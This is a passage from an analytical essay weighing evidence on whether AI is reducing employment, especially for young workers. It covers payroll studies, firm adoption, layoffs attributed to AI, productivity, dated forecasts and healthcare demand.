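The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which the three Stanford economists first published in August 2025 and revised a year later. They use records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample has 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that appear in the records throughout January 2021 to June 2026. They rank occupations by AI exposure and divide them into five groups.

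Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The study's main figure compares the two:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with their employment in other occupations. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

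For every 100 young people employed in the sample in November 2022, there were about 98 in June 2026, so the 19% figure does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. The number in the more exposed occupations fell from about 57 to 51, while the number in the others rose from about 43 to 47. Over the same period, though, employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11%. Across all ages, it grew by 6% overall and by about 4% even in the most exposed occupations.

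News reports have quoted 13%, then 16%, then 19% from successive versions of the study, which makes the gap seem to have grown faster than it did. The first two figures are adjusted for changes at each company, but the third is not. The unadjusted gap was 15% in July 2025. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the revision, acknowledges that the adjusted estimates have become more sensitive to choices of method.

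Two other findings suggest that AI is a cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of Claude use to separate tasks that AI does in place of workers from tasks that it helps them do. Young people's employment fell where AI often did the work itself, but not where it mostly helped workers. It also fell most in the states that use Claude most, by about 19% in the occupations most exposed to AI.

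The study's main weakness is that ADP's clients include too many large firms and exposed occupations to be typical of the whole economy. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by only 2 percentage points from 2022 to 2024, and the margin of error included zero. In ADP's payroll records, it grew by 13 points. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, but very different ones for education, health and public administration, so the study is more convincing about office work than about young workers in general.

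### Comparing young and older workers

If young people's employment falls in jobs exposed to AI, employment in those jobs may be falling for workers of all ages. Economists check this by comparing young workers with older ones in the same jobs, then making the same comparison in less exposed jobs. This is a form of difference-in-differences, which compares how much groups have changed rather than how large they are.

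*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) applies it to government employment records from 21 states. The paper compares workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44, and the most exposed fifth of industries with the rest. The table converts the results to percentages and shows the same calculation for two earlier recessions and their aftermaths. The recent comparison starts from average employment between October 2021 and September 2022.

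| Change in employment | 2001 recession | 2008–09 recession | 2021–22 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Young, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Older, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Older, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Young workers' relative loss | 15% | 18% | 16% |

To get the last figure, start each group at 100:

young workers: 87 ÷ 109 = 0.80

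older workers: 102 ÷ 107 = 0.95

young relative to older: 0.80 ÷ 0.95 = 0.84

Young workers in exposed industries therefore did about 16% worse than we would expect from the other three groups. But they did just as badly after the 2001 and 2008 recessions, before generative AI existed, so a relative loss this large can happen without it. The recent loss is still unusual because it came without a recession. In periods without a recession between 2004 and 2019, the relative change was almost always between an 8% loss and a 9% gain.

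The method assumes that without AI, the gap between exposed and other jobs would have changed equally for both age groups. A general hiring freeze can break that assumption. It affects a 22-year-old trying to become an accountant more than a 40-year-old who already is one. Exposed jobs also more often require a degree, so people enter them later and depend more on hiring in their early twenties. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes research arguing that some estimates of entry-level losses may reflect this effect of a hiring slowdown.

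Movement between the groups can also exaggerate the loss. Suppose 100 young people would have worked in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, but ten become shop assistants instead of programmers. Exposed jobs now employ 90 people and other jobs employ 110. Exposed employment is 18% lower than employment in other jobs, although it fell by only 10% and everyone has work.

Other government data support the direction of the Stanford finding, but not always its size. In *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, Tucker (2026) found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the most exposed industries in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared. Meng and Chen also used the Current Population Survey, a monthly household survey, and found almost no relative loss up to June 2025, then a loss of about 12% between July 2025 and September 2026. The later date fits rather well with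 the idea that improving AI caused the loss. But the number of young people in exposed jobs barely changed in that survey, and the loss shrank to a statistically uncertain 2% when Meng and Chen gave every occupation in every state equal weight.

### Companies that adopt AI

Exposure measures what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. A better test is whether companies that adopt AI hire fewer juniors than those that don't, and the two largest studies of this have conflicting results.

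Hosseini and Lichtinger used LinkedIn résumés to follow about 65 million American workers at more than 280,000 firms. They counted a firm as an AI adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work, which 10,433 had done by March 2025. Junior employment at these firms began to fall relative to other firms in early 2023 and was about 9% lower after six quarters, while senior employment kept to its earlier trend. Junior employment also fell by about 9% relative to senior employment within the same firm, so the decline can't be due to problems that affected all of a firm's workers equally. The decline came mostly from reduced hiring, and juniors already at these firms became less likely to leave.

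However, the adopters are less than 4% of the firms but have about 16% of the jobs, and large firms that recruit AI specialists may have had other reasons to want fewer juniors. The fall also began within months of ChatGPT's release, which is very early for AI to have taken over much work. Employers' expectations that AI would do so later could explain the timing, but Hosseini and Lichtinger can't test this directly. Their comparison also doesn't show how many junior jobs the country lost, since people the adopters turned away may have found work elsewhere.

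In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked a late-2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers, at 7,000 workplaces in 11 AI-exposed occupations, to official records of pay, hours and employment. Young people's employment had fallen in several of these occupations in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not.

The estimate is precise enough to limit how much chatbots could have contributed. Early-career workers' share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, and the share fell by at most 0.33 points more there than elsewhere:

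0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 percentage points

Chatbots at these workplaces could therefore account for less than a quarter of the fall. The study may miss some of AI's effect, because 40% of workers had used chatbots even where employers did nothing to promote them. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is also a smaller step than hiring someone to rebuild the company's work around AI. The records stop in December 2024, before AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own became common, but this doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the American firms had already cut junior hiring by then.

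A March 2026 paper by Lodefalk and colleagues falls between the two. In Swedish records, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI was 5.5% lower by early 2025, after allowing for changes at each employer, while employment of the oldest workers had risen 1.3%. Lodefalk and colleagues attribute part of the decline to higher interest rates.

### Studies that find little change

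Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (October 2025) tracks the whole American workforce. It reported that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the change had begun before AI became widespread. It also reported no visible connection between exposure to AI and employment or unemployment.

Such a broad comparison could easily miss an effect on beginners, because 22- to 25-year-olds make up less than 10% of the workers even in the Stanford sample. It is also too imprecise to rule out a small effect on everyone. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026), Meng and Chen note that American workers reported saving only 1.4% to 2.2% of their working hours with AI. When they re-estimated the Yale comparison, they could not rule out that employers had cut employment by the full amount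 of time saved.

Unemployment among recent graduates more directly shows whether they are finding work. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, puts the rate for new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines June, July and August, when many graduates look for their first job. The rate did not jump in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed makes the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

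This doesn't contradict the payroll study, since graduates who settle for jobs less exposed to AI aren't unemployed. AI may therefore have affected which jobs young people get more than whether they get one.

Employers' accounts fit this too. According to Ma's article, the New York Fed's 2025 survey found that firms using AI were much more likely to retrain workers than to dismiss them. NTD's *Hiring Outlook for College Graduates Worst in 5 Years, US Employers Say* reports that 61% of surveyed employers said they were not replacing junior roles with AI, 25% were unsure and 14% were discussing it. Surveys like these probably understate the effect on hiring, because employers may not count a job they never advertised as one AI replaced.

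### Other explanations for weak hiring

Each explanation predicts losses in somewhat different places and at different times.

| Explanation | Where losses should appear | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Jobs with tasks that people use AI to automate | After late 2022, growing as AI improves |
| Interest rates | Industries that depend on borrowing | From 2022, easing after rates fall |
| Over-hiring in 2021–2022 | Mainly technology companies | Until employment returns to its earlier level |
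| Tax on software research | Software developers | From 2022, easing after Congress changed the rule in 2025 |
| Offshoring and remote work | Jobs that people can do from anywhere | Gradually |
| More graduates | Graduates' pay and unemployment | Gradually |

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that the pattern in the Stanford data is probably not an early sign of AI's effects, and rising rates are one of the main alternative explanations. But industries that depend heavily on borrowing, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the estimated loss for the most exposed young workers stayed at about 18 percentage points. Their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects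 goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work. Tucker estimates that monetary policy explains up to a quarter of young workers' relative losses.

After adjusting for changes at each company, the Stanford economists found in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that the decline became statistically clear only in 2024. That timing fits AI as the cause better than a fall in 2022 would. But Tucker found that hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release.

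Over-hiring explains part of the fall from the pandemic peak. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose about 13 percentage points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020. By November 2022 it had fallen back to the 2018–2019 level. If employers had only been correcting their over-hiring, the fall should have stopped there, but it continued for about another 17 points. Excluding technology firms or computer occupations also barely changes the results.

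That check counts against the tax explanation too. From 2022, American companies had to deduct the cost of software development over five years instead of all at once. The first year counted as only half a year, so a company that earned $1 million and spent $1 million on American developers could deduct just $100,000. It owed tax on $900,000 of profit that it had not made. The rule gave companies a good reason to hire fewer developers, but it doesn't explain why they would hire fewer bookkeepers.

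Remote work is harder to rule out as a cause of the decline in entry-level jobs. Companies can send remote jobs abroad, and beginners may learn less when their colleagues are at home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar decline in AI-exposed jobs that people have to do in person, such as bank teller and receptionist. But they cite Lambert and Schindler, who used other data and found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and the decline. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that unemployment in summer 2026 was higher in occupations that allow remote work.

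A larger number of graduates could explain why more of them are unemployed or badly paid, but not why fewer young people hold the jobs that graduates usually take. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, their estimate of the loss fell from 18 to 9 percentage points. The lower estimate is better if something else, such as lost schooling during the pandemic, has hurt graduate jobs. But if employers need fewer graduates because AI can do what they learned, this adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

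A general lack of hiring has probably hurt young people, whatever effect AI has had. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is unlikely to be the main cause, because unemployment has risen for young people both with and without degrees. Another article in the institute's series attributes the problem to a low hiring rate. Low hiring explains the rise common to both groups, but AI could still have made the problem worse in jobs exposed to it.

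Rodgers and Kassens tried to separate several of these influences in the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*. According to Higher Ed Dive, they attributed roughly a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills. This estimate doesn't measure how many junior jobs AI has replaced, because employers can want AI skills without using AI to do beginners' work.

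### Call centres

Call centres are a good test of Hinton's forecast because he named them and chatbots can already answer many routine questions. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries the firm studied, half of the workers who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

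Yet the Philippine industry association says that its contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026). Both reports could be right, because companies in rich countries may be using chatbots for the simplest calls and moving the rest to cheaper workers abroad. The Philippine figure also includes other kinds of office work, and it comes from an association that has an interest in making the industry look healthy.

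So far this looks like modest displacement. If AI had made every agent five times as productive, as it did Hinton's niece, and call volume had stayed the same, four in five jobs would have gone. The fall of 5.3% in less than three years is a real change after a decade of growth, but it is small enough for employers to manage by not replacing people who leave.

### Programmers

AI has changed programming more than almost any other occupation, but the evidence on jobs is mixed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered developers to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

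Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. The difference matters for employment because, with a price elasticity of demand of 0.5, the earlier formula implies that a 180% rise in productivity would remove 40% of jobs, while a 30% rise would remove about 12%.

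Employment figures depend heavily on which job title is counted. IntuitionLabs (2026) relays figures from IEEE Spectrum showing that employment fell by 27.5% for "programmers" between 2023 and 2025, but by only 0.3% for "software developers". Programmers in this narrow sense mostly write code to someone else's design, while developers also decide what to build. The difference could reflect AI taking over the easier part of the work, but employers may also have retitled some programmers as developers.

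Entry-level software developers seem to be doing worse than experienced ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues name software development among the occupations in which young people's employment has fallen substantially, and the recent recovery in job postings was mostly for senior roles. But a 2026 study by Baird and colleagues, cited by Meng and Chen, found that companies adopting Copilot, an AI coding assistant, hired more entry-level software engineers. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on Danish developers, though their estimates for single occupations are imprecise.

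For a time after ChatGPT's release, pay grew somewhat faster for American developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones. Companies may have stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners, which would increase the younger group's average pay even if no one got a raise.

### Who trains the next seniors

Junior jobs also prepare people for senior work. Beginners' routine work has traditionally offset part of the cost of training them, and AI makes that work less valuable. A company can avoid this cost by hiring experienced people from its competitors, but only while some companies keep training beginners.

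The damage would take years to appear. Suppose a profession has 1,000 senior workers, 50 of whom retire each year, and juniors take five years to become senior. If employers cut the number of juniors they train from 50 a year to 25, they save money at once, and the number of seniors stays at 1,000 for five years. It then falls by 25 a year, reaching 750 fifteen years after the cut. Employers could respond by promoting people sooner, and Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior promotion rates had risen slightly at companies adopting AI.

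Whether a shortage of senior staff matters depends on how quickly AI improves. Employers won't need as many replacements if AI can do the work of today's senior staff by the time they retire. Otherwise, employers will have to pay more for the experienced people who remain and start training beginners again. Those beginners will need at least five years to become senior staff.

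## Whether unemployment is rising across the economy

Unemployment in the United States fell during 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Welcome to the new zero*, reports an official rate of 4.0% for November, the lowest since January 2025. The rate was 4.6% in November 2025, according to Haver Analytics. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which copies the official release, reports 6.9 million unemployed people. In a labour force of about 170.5 million, a 10% rate would mean 17 million unemployed, about 10 million more. To count as mass unemployment, the rate would also have to stay that high for longer than an ordinary recession.

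British unemployment was 4.6% in July to September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6% as Pay Growth Slows in July-September* (2026). It had been 4.9% in the Institute for Employment Studies' *Labour Market Statistics, September 2026* (2026). But ActionForex's *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6%* (2026) reports that the number of employees on payrolls fell by 34,000 and that vacancies were at their lowest since 2014, excluding the pandemic. The Office for National Statistics also warns that changes to its survey make short-term movements less certain, so the fall in unemployment may not be real.

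The euro area usually has higher unemployment. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, put the rate at 6.3% in November 2025. The annual rate was above 10% from 2011 to 2015, after the financial and debt crises, so rich countries have recently had mass unemployment that AI did not cause.

### Why American unemployment fell

The American rate fell because fewer people were looking for work, not because more people had jobs. Two other official figures show this. The participation rate is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one, and the employment rate is the share who have a job. Together they determine the unemployment rate:

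unemployment rate = 1 − (employment rate ÷ participation rate)

| | November 2025 | November 2026 | Mass unemployment, at 2026 participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation rate | 62.5% | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| Employment rate | 59.6% | 59.3% | 55.6% |
| Unemployment rate | 4.6% | 4.0% | 10% |

If participation had stayed at 62.5% and the employment rate had still fallen to 59.3%, unemployment would have risen to 5.1%. The drop in the employment rate is within the Bureau of Labor Statistics' published margin of error and could be chance, but the drop in participation is too large for that. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that the labour force shrank by a million people in a year. Gould, in *A weakening labor market*, therefore says unemployment fell in November for the "wrong" reasons.

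AI could have pushed some of these people out, but the population is also ageing and fewer immigrants are arriving. Economists use "breakeven" to mean the number of jobs a country must add each month to keep its unemployment rate steady. Lichtenberg cites Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas research estimating that American breakeven fell from about 250,000 jobs a month in 2023 to slightly below zero in late 2025, mainly because of lower immigration. Other estimates for 2026 range from 20,000 to 50,000.

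This makes weak job growth poor evidence that AI is displacing workers. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, which caused some alarm, but changes of less than about 122,000 in the official survey can't be reliably distinguished from zero. Employers added an average of 71,000 jobs a month in 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), up from 9,700 a month in 2025, according to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026).

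If AI were driving many people to give up looking for work, the number of people who want a job but aren't searching should be growing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put that number at 6.0 million in October, about the same as the month before. Only 448,000 of them had stopped looking because they believed there were no jobs for them.

### What the unemployment rate misses

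Counting all 6.0 million as unemployed would have raised October's rate from 4.1% to 7.4%. The bureau's broadest measure, which also counts people who have looked for work in the past year but not the past month and part-time workers who want full-time jobs, was 7.9%, the same as in June. Hidden unemployment is therefore considerable but does not seem to be growing quickly.

Even the broadest measure of unemployment leaves out a clerk who takes a full-time job at half the pay, or a graduate who stays at university because nobody will hire her. Pay figures capture some of this. Average hourly earnings rose 3% in the year to November while prices rose 3.7%, according to Rainey, so the average hour of work bought less than a year earlier. Inflation is enough to explain that fall without AI.

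Unemployment by occupation is a closer test of Hinton's forecast, since he expects mundane intellectual labour to go first. In October the rate was 3.7% among office and administrative workers, slightly below the 3.9% for everyone (before seasonal adjustment). It was 5.6% among people who drive vehicles and move goods, though AI can do much less of their work. The information industry, which includes software publishing, film and news, had a rate of 6.4%, one of the highest. These figures are an imperfect measure because the bureau classifies unemployed people by their last job. A former clerk who becomes a delivery driver and then loses that job counts as an unemployed driver.

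People who have jobs are mostly keeping them, but people without jobs are having a harder time. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that employers laid off or dismissed 1% of their workers in October, close to the lowest rate on record, but new hires equaled only 3.4% of the workforce. About 28% of the unemployed have been out of work for at least 27 weeks, which an economist at the job site Indeed, cited by Lichtenberg, said was the highest share outside a recession since 1950.

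If companies were using AI to avoid replacing people who leave, as some seem to be doing with beginners, we would expect low hiring and few layoffs. But nervous employers behave the same way when interest rates are high, and workers who are afraid to resign leave fewer vacancies for others. The latest figures don't fit the AI explanation well. Job openings rose in October by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, both full of work that AI can do. Openings don't always lead to hires, and one month is weak evidence, but professional and business services also added 269,000 jobs in the year to October.

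### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that US employers announce and records the reasons they give. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives the totals, and *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026) gives the number blamed on AI. The 2025 figure for AI is calculated from the reported rise of 160%.

| Announced cuts, January to November | 2025 | 2026 |
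|---|---|---|
| Blamed on AI | about 55,000 | 142,393 |
| All other reasons | about 1,116,000 | about 550,000 |
| Total | 1,170,821 | 692,510 |
| AI's share | 5% | 21% |

AI's share of announced job cuts quadrupled partly because other cuts halved. More than half of the fall in the total came from government, which had announced exceptionally large cuts in 2025. Still, the number of cuts blamed on AI grew a great deal even as the total fell.

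Job cuts blamed on AI remain small beside ordinary turnover. *Job Market* (Carter, 2026) reports that American employers laid off or dismissed 1.567 million people in October. Cuts blamed on AI averaged about 13,000 a month, less than 1% of that. If all 142,393 people included in those cuts had lost their jobs and were still looking for work, they would account for less than 0.1 percentage points of the unemployment rate.

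Challenger counts announced job cuts, which a company may take years to carry out or may abandon. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would use automation to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. A few large plans can also change the monthly figure sharply. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November, more than 16 times as many as in October. The count also leaves out jobs that companies stop filling without an announcement, which may be the main way AI has reduced employment so far.

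Companies may also misstate why they are cutting jobs. In January 2026 the consultancy Oxford Economics argued that some were blaming AI for cuts they were making for ordinary reasons. Investors would generally rather hear that a company is replacing staff with new technology than that it hired too many people or is losing customers. Oxford Economics noted that employers had blamed AI for less than 5% of the cuts announced in 2025, and that productivity was not accelerating as it should if AI were replacing many workers.

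The motive is believable, but it doesn't show how many employers are misreporting. The point about AI's small share is also out of date, because the share is now 21%. Andy Challenger, an executive at the consultancy, said the companies citing AI in November included insurers and consumer product makers and were tying it to long-term plans, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). A long-term plan is less likely to be an excuse for one bad quarter, but it is harder to check.

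Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports a sensible standard from Challenger and the labour-data firm Lightcast that an employer's plan must name the work AI changes. Outsiders could test an insurer's statement that AI now reads its routine claims, but not one that mentions only "AI efficiency". Some companies may also dismiss people to pay for data centres, in which case AI is the reason for the cuts even though it doesn't do the work of the people dismissed.

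### What productivity should look like

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the country would produce as much as before with fewer people, and output per hour would jump. Suppose that AI raised unemployment from 4% to 10% while total output and everyone's hours stayed the same. Ninety people would then produce what 96 used to:

96 ÷ 90 = 1.067

Output per hour would rise by 6.7%. Spread over three years, that would add about 2.2 percentage points a year to ordinary growth of perhaps 1.5% to 2%, bringing productivity growth to around 4% a year.

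Unemployment is not rising across the economy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) that output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. This is good evidence that AI is not yet replacing workers on a scale that could cause mass unemployment. It can't rule out smaller losses, such as the 142,393 announced cuts, which are less than 0.1% of the workforce and far too few to show up in national productivity.

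The economy as a whole grew faster, at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter. That figure scales one quarter's growth up to a year, so it is not directly comparable with the annual change in productivity. AI investment also raised it, and building a data centre adds to output whether or not its computers ever replace workers. For now this construction creates work, and AI investment has helped manufacturing add 101,000 jobs since December 2025. These gains may be hiding some jobs lost to AI elsewhere, which would be easier to see if construction slowed.

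Faster productivity growth would not prove Hinton right either. American productivity grew by nearly 3% a year between 1995 and 2004, as companies learned to use computers and the internet, and unemployment fell to about 4% in 2000. Rapid productivity growth would be worrying if employment fell at the same time.

People who expect AI to transform work can reply that productivity always lags behind technology. The economic historian Paul David described in 1990 how factory owners first used electricity to replace the steam engine that drove all their machines through shafts and belts. They gained little until they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which took decades. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson have since shown how such a change can make productivity look worse at first. A company with 100 employees might assign ten of them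 to rebuild its work around AI for a year. Its measured productivity falls that year because official statistics count the ten people's hours but leave out most of the value of what they are building.

This is a good reason not to treat 2.1% as a forecast for 2030, but it does little to show that mass replacement is already happening unseen. While a company is still learning to use AI, it needs its existing staff to do the work, so the lag in productivity gains should delay most of the job losses too. The exception is a company that dismisses people early because it expects AI to replace them soon. If AI then disappoints, the company will have to hire again or produce less.

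### Forecasts with a date

Hinton gave no year for mass unemployment, but others have made forecasts specific enough to check. The best-known is from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

| Forecast for US unemployment | Made | Due | Result by December 2026 |
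|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: could reach 10% to 20% | May 2025 | May 2026 to May 2030 | Not at the early end; still open |
| Federal Reserve policymakers (median): 4.4% | December 2025 | Last quarter of 2026 | 4.1% in October and 4.0% in November, so probably too high |
| Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute: 6% if AI advances rapidly | October 2025 to February 2026 | 2030 | Open |
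| Bill Adams, Fifth Third Commercial Bank: below 4% if job growth stays on trend | December 2026 | 2027 | Open |

The earliest date in Amodei's range has passed with unemployment between 4.1% and 4.3%. To reach 10% by May 2030, the rate would have to rise six percentage points in 42 months. That is possible, since it rose five points in the 22 months between December 2007 and October 2009, but that was during the worst recession in decades. Amodei also predicted that AI would cause the rise, so if a financial crash took unemployment to 10% in 2029, he would be right only about the rate.

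His forecast will be hard to prove wrong even in 2030, because he said only that this "could" happen, which a person could say whether they thought the chance was 20% or 80%. The economists' 6% figure applies only if AI advances very rapidly, so if AI improves more slowly, we will never learn whether they were right about its effect.

Hinton's remark on CNN in December 2025 was a forecast of AI's capabilities in 2026, not of unemployment, so falling unemployment does not refute it. AI did improve quickly in 2026, at least on METR's software tasks. It is much less clear whether AI can now replace "many, many jobs", and Hinton never said how many he meant.

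eWeek attributed a more testable prediction to Hinton, that AI would eliminate millions of jobs by 2026. American employers have blamed AI for 214,218 announced job cuts since Challenger began tracking it as a separate reason in 2023. The total loss may be larger, since AI may also have led employers to hire fewer people, but there is no sign in the national figures that it runs into the millions.

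## Whether healthcare jobs are safe

In The Singju Post's transcript of the June 2025 podcast, Hinton calls healthcare jobs "much more elastic" than work such as answering complaints, because he sees "almost no limit" to how much healthcare people can absorb. If AI made doctors five times as efficient, he says, "we could all have five times as much healthcare for the same price".

Burleigh (2025), in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says this sector will be safe*, reported that even in healthcare only the "very skilled" would hold down a job, but Hinton used that phrase about new jobs in general. Hinton did not say that everyone in healthcare would keep their job. His clearest example of work that needs fewer people is his niece's job, dealing with complaints to a health service.

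### Five times the care for the same money

If people get five times as much care for the same money, the price elasticity of demand (*e*) in the earlier employment formula is exactly 1, so the number of doctors stays the same. Healthcare would keep its workers but have no new jobs for people who lose office work. It would add jobs only if the elasticity were above 1 or the need for care grew for some other reason.

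Hinton also treats doctors' time as the whole cost of care when he says "same price". If it is a fifth of the cost, and the rest pays for nurses, drugs, equipment and buildings, making doctors five times as efficient lowers the total cost by only 16%. The old budget then buys 1.19 times as much care, which takes 24% of the doctors, and the money saved on doctors pays for the extra nurses, drugs and equipment. Keeping every doctor busy would take five times as many treatments, at 4.2 times the original cost.

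### The RAND experiment

The best evidence on how patients respond to price comes from an experiment that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran from 1974 to 1982. It randomly assigned families in six parts of the United States to different insurance plans. Some families got free care. Others paid 25%, 50% or 95% of each bill until they reached a yearly limit of at most $1,000, after which the insurance paid everything. Random assignment kept sicker or richer families from being concentrated in any one plan.

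Willard Manning and colleagues reported in 1987 that spending on care was about 31% lower under the least generous insurance than when care was free. A rough elasticity comes from dividing each change by the average of its two values. If care falls from 100 to 69 while the patient's share of the bill rises from 0% to 95%:

change in care = 31 ÷ 84.5 = 0.37

change in price = 95 ÷ 47.5 = 2

elasticity = 0.37 ÷ 2 = 0.18

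Manning and colleagues used a more careful method and estimated the elasticity at about 0.2. (Economists usually write −0.2, because people buy less as the price rises.) At that value, making healthcare workers five times as productive would increase the amount of care by only 38%, and employment would fall to 28% of its old level.

The experiment also casts doubt on the idea that demand for care is almost unlimited. People who paid nothing used only about 45% more care than people who paid nearly the full price. Even free care takes time, and few people want an operation they don't need.

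But the figure of 0.2 is a rough estimate. A family expecting a hospital stay knew it would soon reach the yearly limit, after which care would be free, so it is hard to say what price the family thought it was paying. The experiment also excluded older people, who use the most care, and could not measure demand for treatments that did not exist yet.

### Who pays for care

Patients rarely pay the full price of their care, so even a perfect measure of how they respond to price would not be enough to predict how many healthcare workers will have jobs. Suppose a patient pays $20 for an appointment and the insurer pays $180. If AI reduces the total cost to $40 and the insurer keeps the patient's fee at $20, the patient has no new reason to book another appointment. The insurer saves $160 and decides whether to spend it on more care, lower premiums or keep it as profit.

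Where a government provides free care on a fixed budget, patients wait for it. Take a clinic with ten doctors who each see 1,000 patients a year, in a town where people want 15,000 appointments:

| Productivity of each doctor | Appointments the ten could provide | Appointments people want | Doctors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 10,000 | 15,000 | 10, with a queue |
| 1.5 times | 15,000 | 15,000 | 10 |
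| 3 times | 30,000 | 15,000 | 5 |
| 5 times | 50,000 | 15,000 | 3 |

At first the clinic provides more care for the same money and cuts no jobs, as Hinton expects. Once the queue is gone, further productivity gains reduce the number of doctors it needs. How long healthcare jobs are safe therefore depends partly on how much care people are waiting for, which RAND's experiment did not measure.

An ageing population adds to the queue every year. As an approximation, when *e* is below 1:

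growth in jobs = growth in need − (1 − *e*) × growth in productivity

If need grows by 2% a year and *e* is 0.2, jobs increase as long as productivity rises by less than 2.5% a year. If productivity rose fivefold over twenty years, or about 8% a year, jobs would shrink by more than 4% a year despite the ageing population. The same rise spread over fifty years would reduce jobs by less than 1% a year.

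Doctors need years of supervised hospital training, and the number of training posts limits how many can qualify. Many hospitals would employ more doctors if they could find them, so AI that makes doctors more productive may make up for these vacancies before it threatens anyone's job. Licensing laws also prevent hospitals from letting an AI system practise medicine in a doctor's place, though legislators can change those laws.

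### Healthcare employment in 2026

For now, healthcare accounts for about 45% of American job growth. Vaidya (2026), in *Healthcare job growth slows amid sluggish economy*, reports that it added about 30,000 jobs a month over the past year, while the whole economy added 67,000.

The share is larger still when social assistance, which includes childcare and help for elderly people at home, is added to healthcare. Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026) puts their combined employment at 24.0 million in November, up 470,500 in a year. The two sectors employ roughly one in seven American workers but provided well over half of the new jobs. Over the same year, employment fell by 109,000 in the information industry and 103,000 in finance and property.

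Healthcare job growth slowed in November, when the sector added 17,000 jobs after almost 42,000 in October. One month is weak evidence of a trend. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that the latest revisions removed 78,000 jobs from the national totals for September and October, so November's figures may change too.

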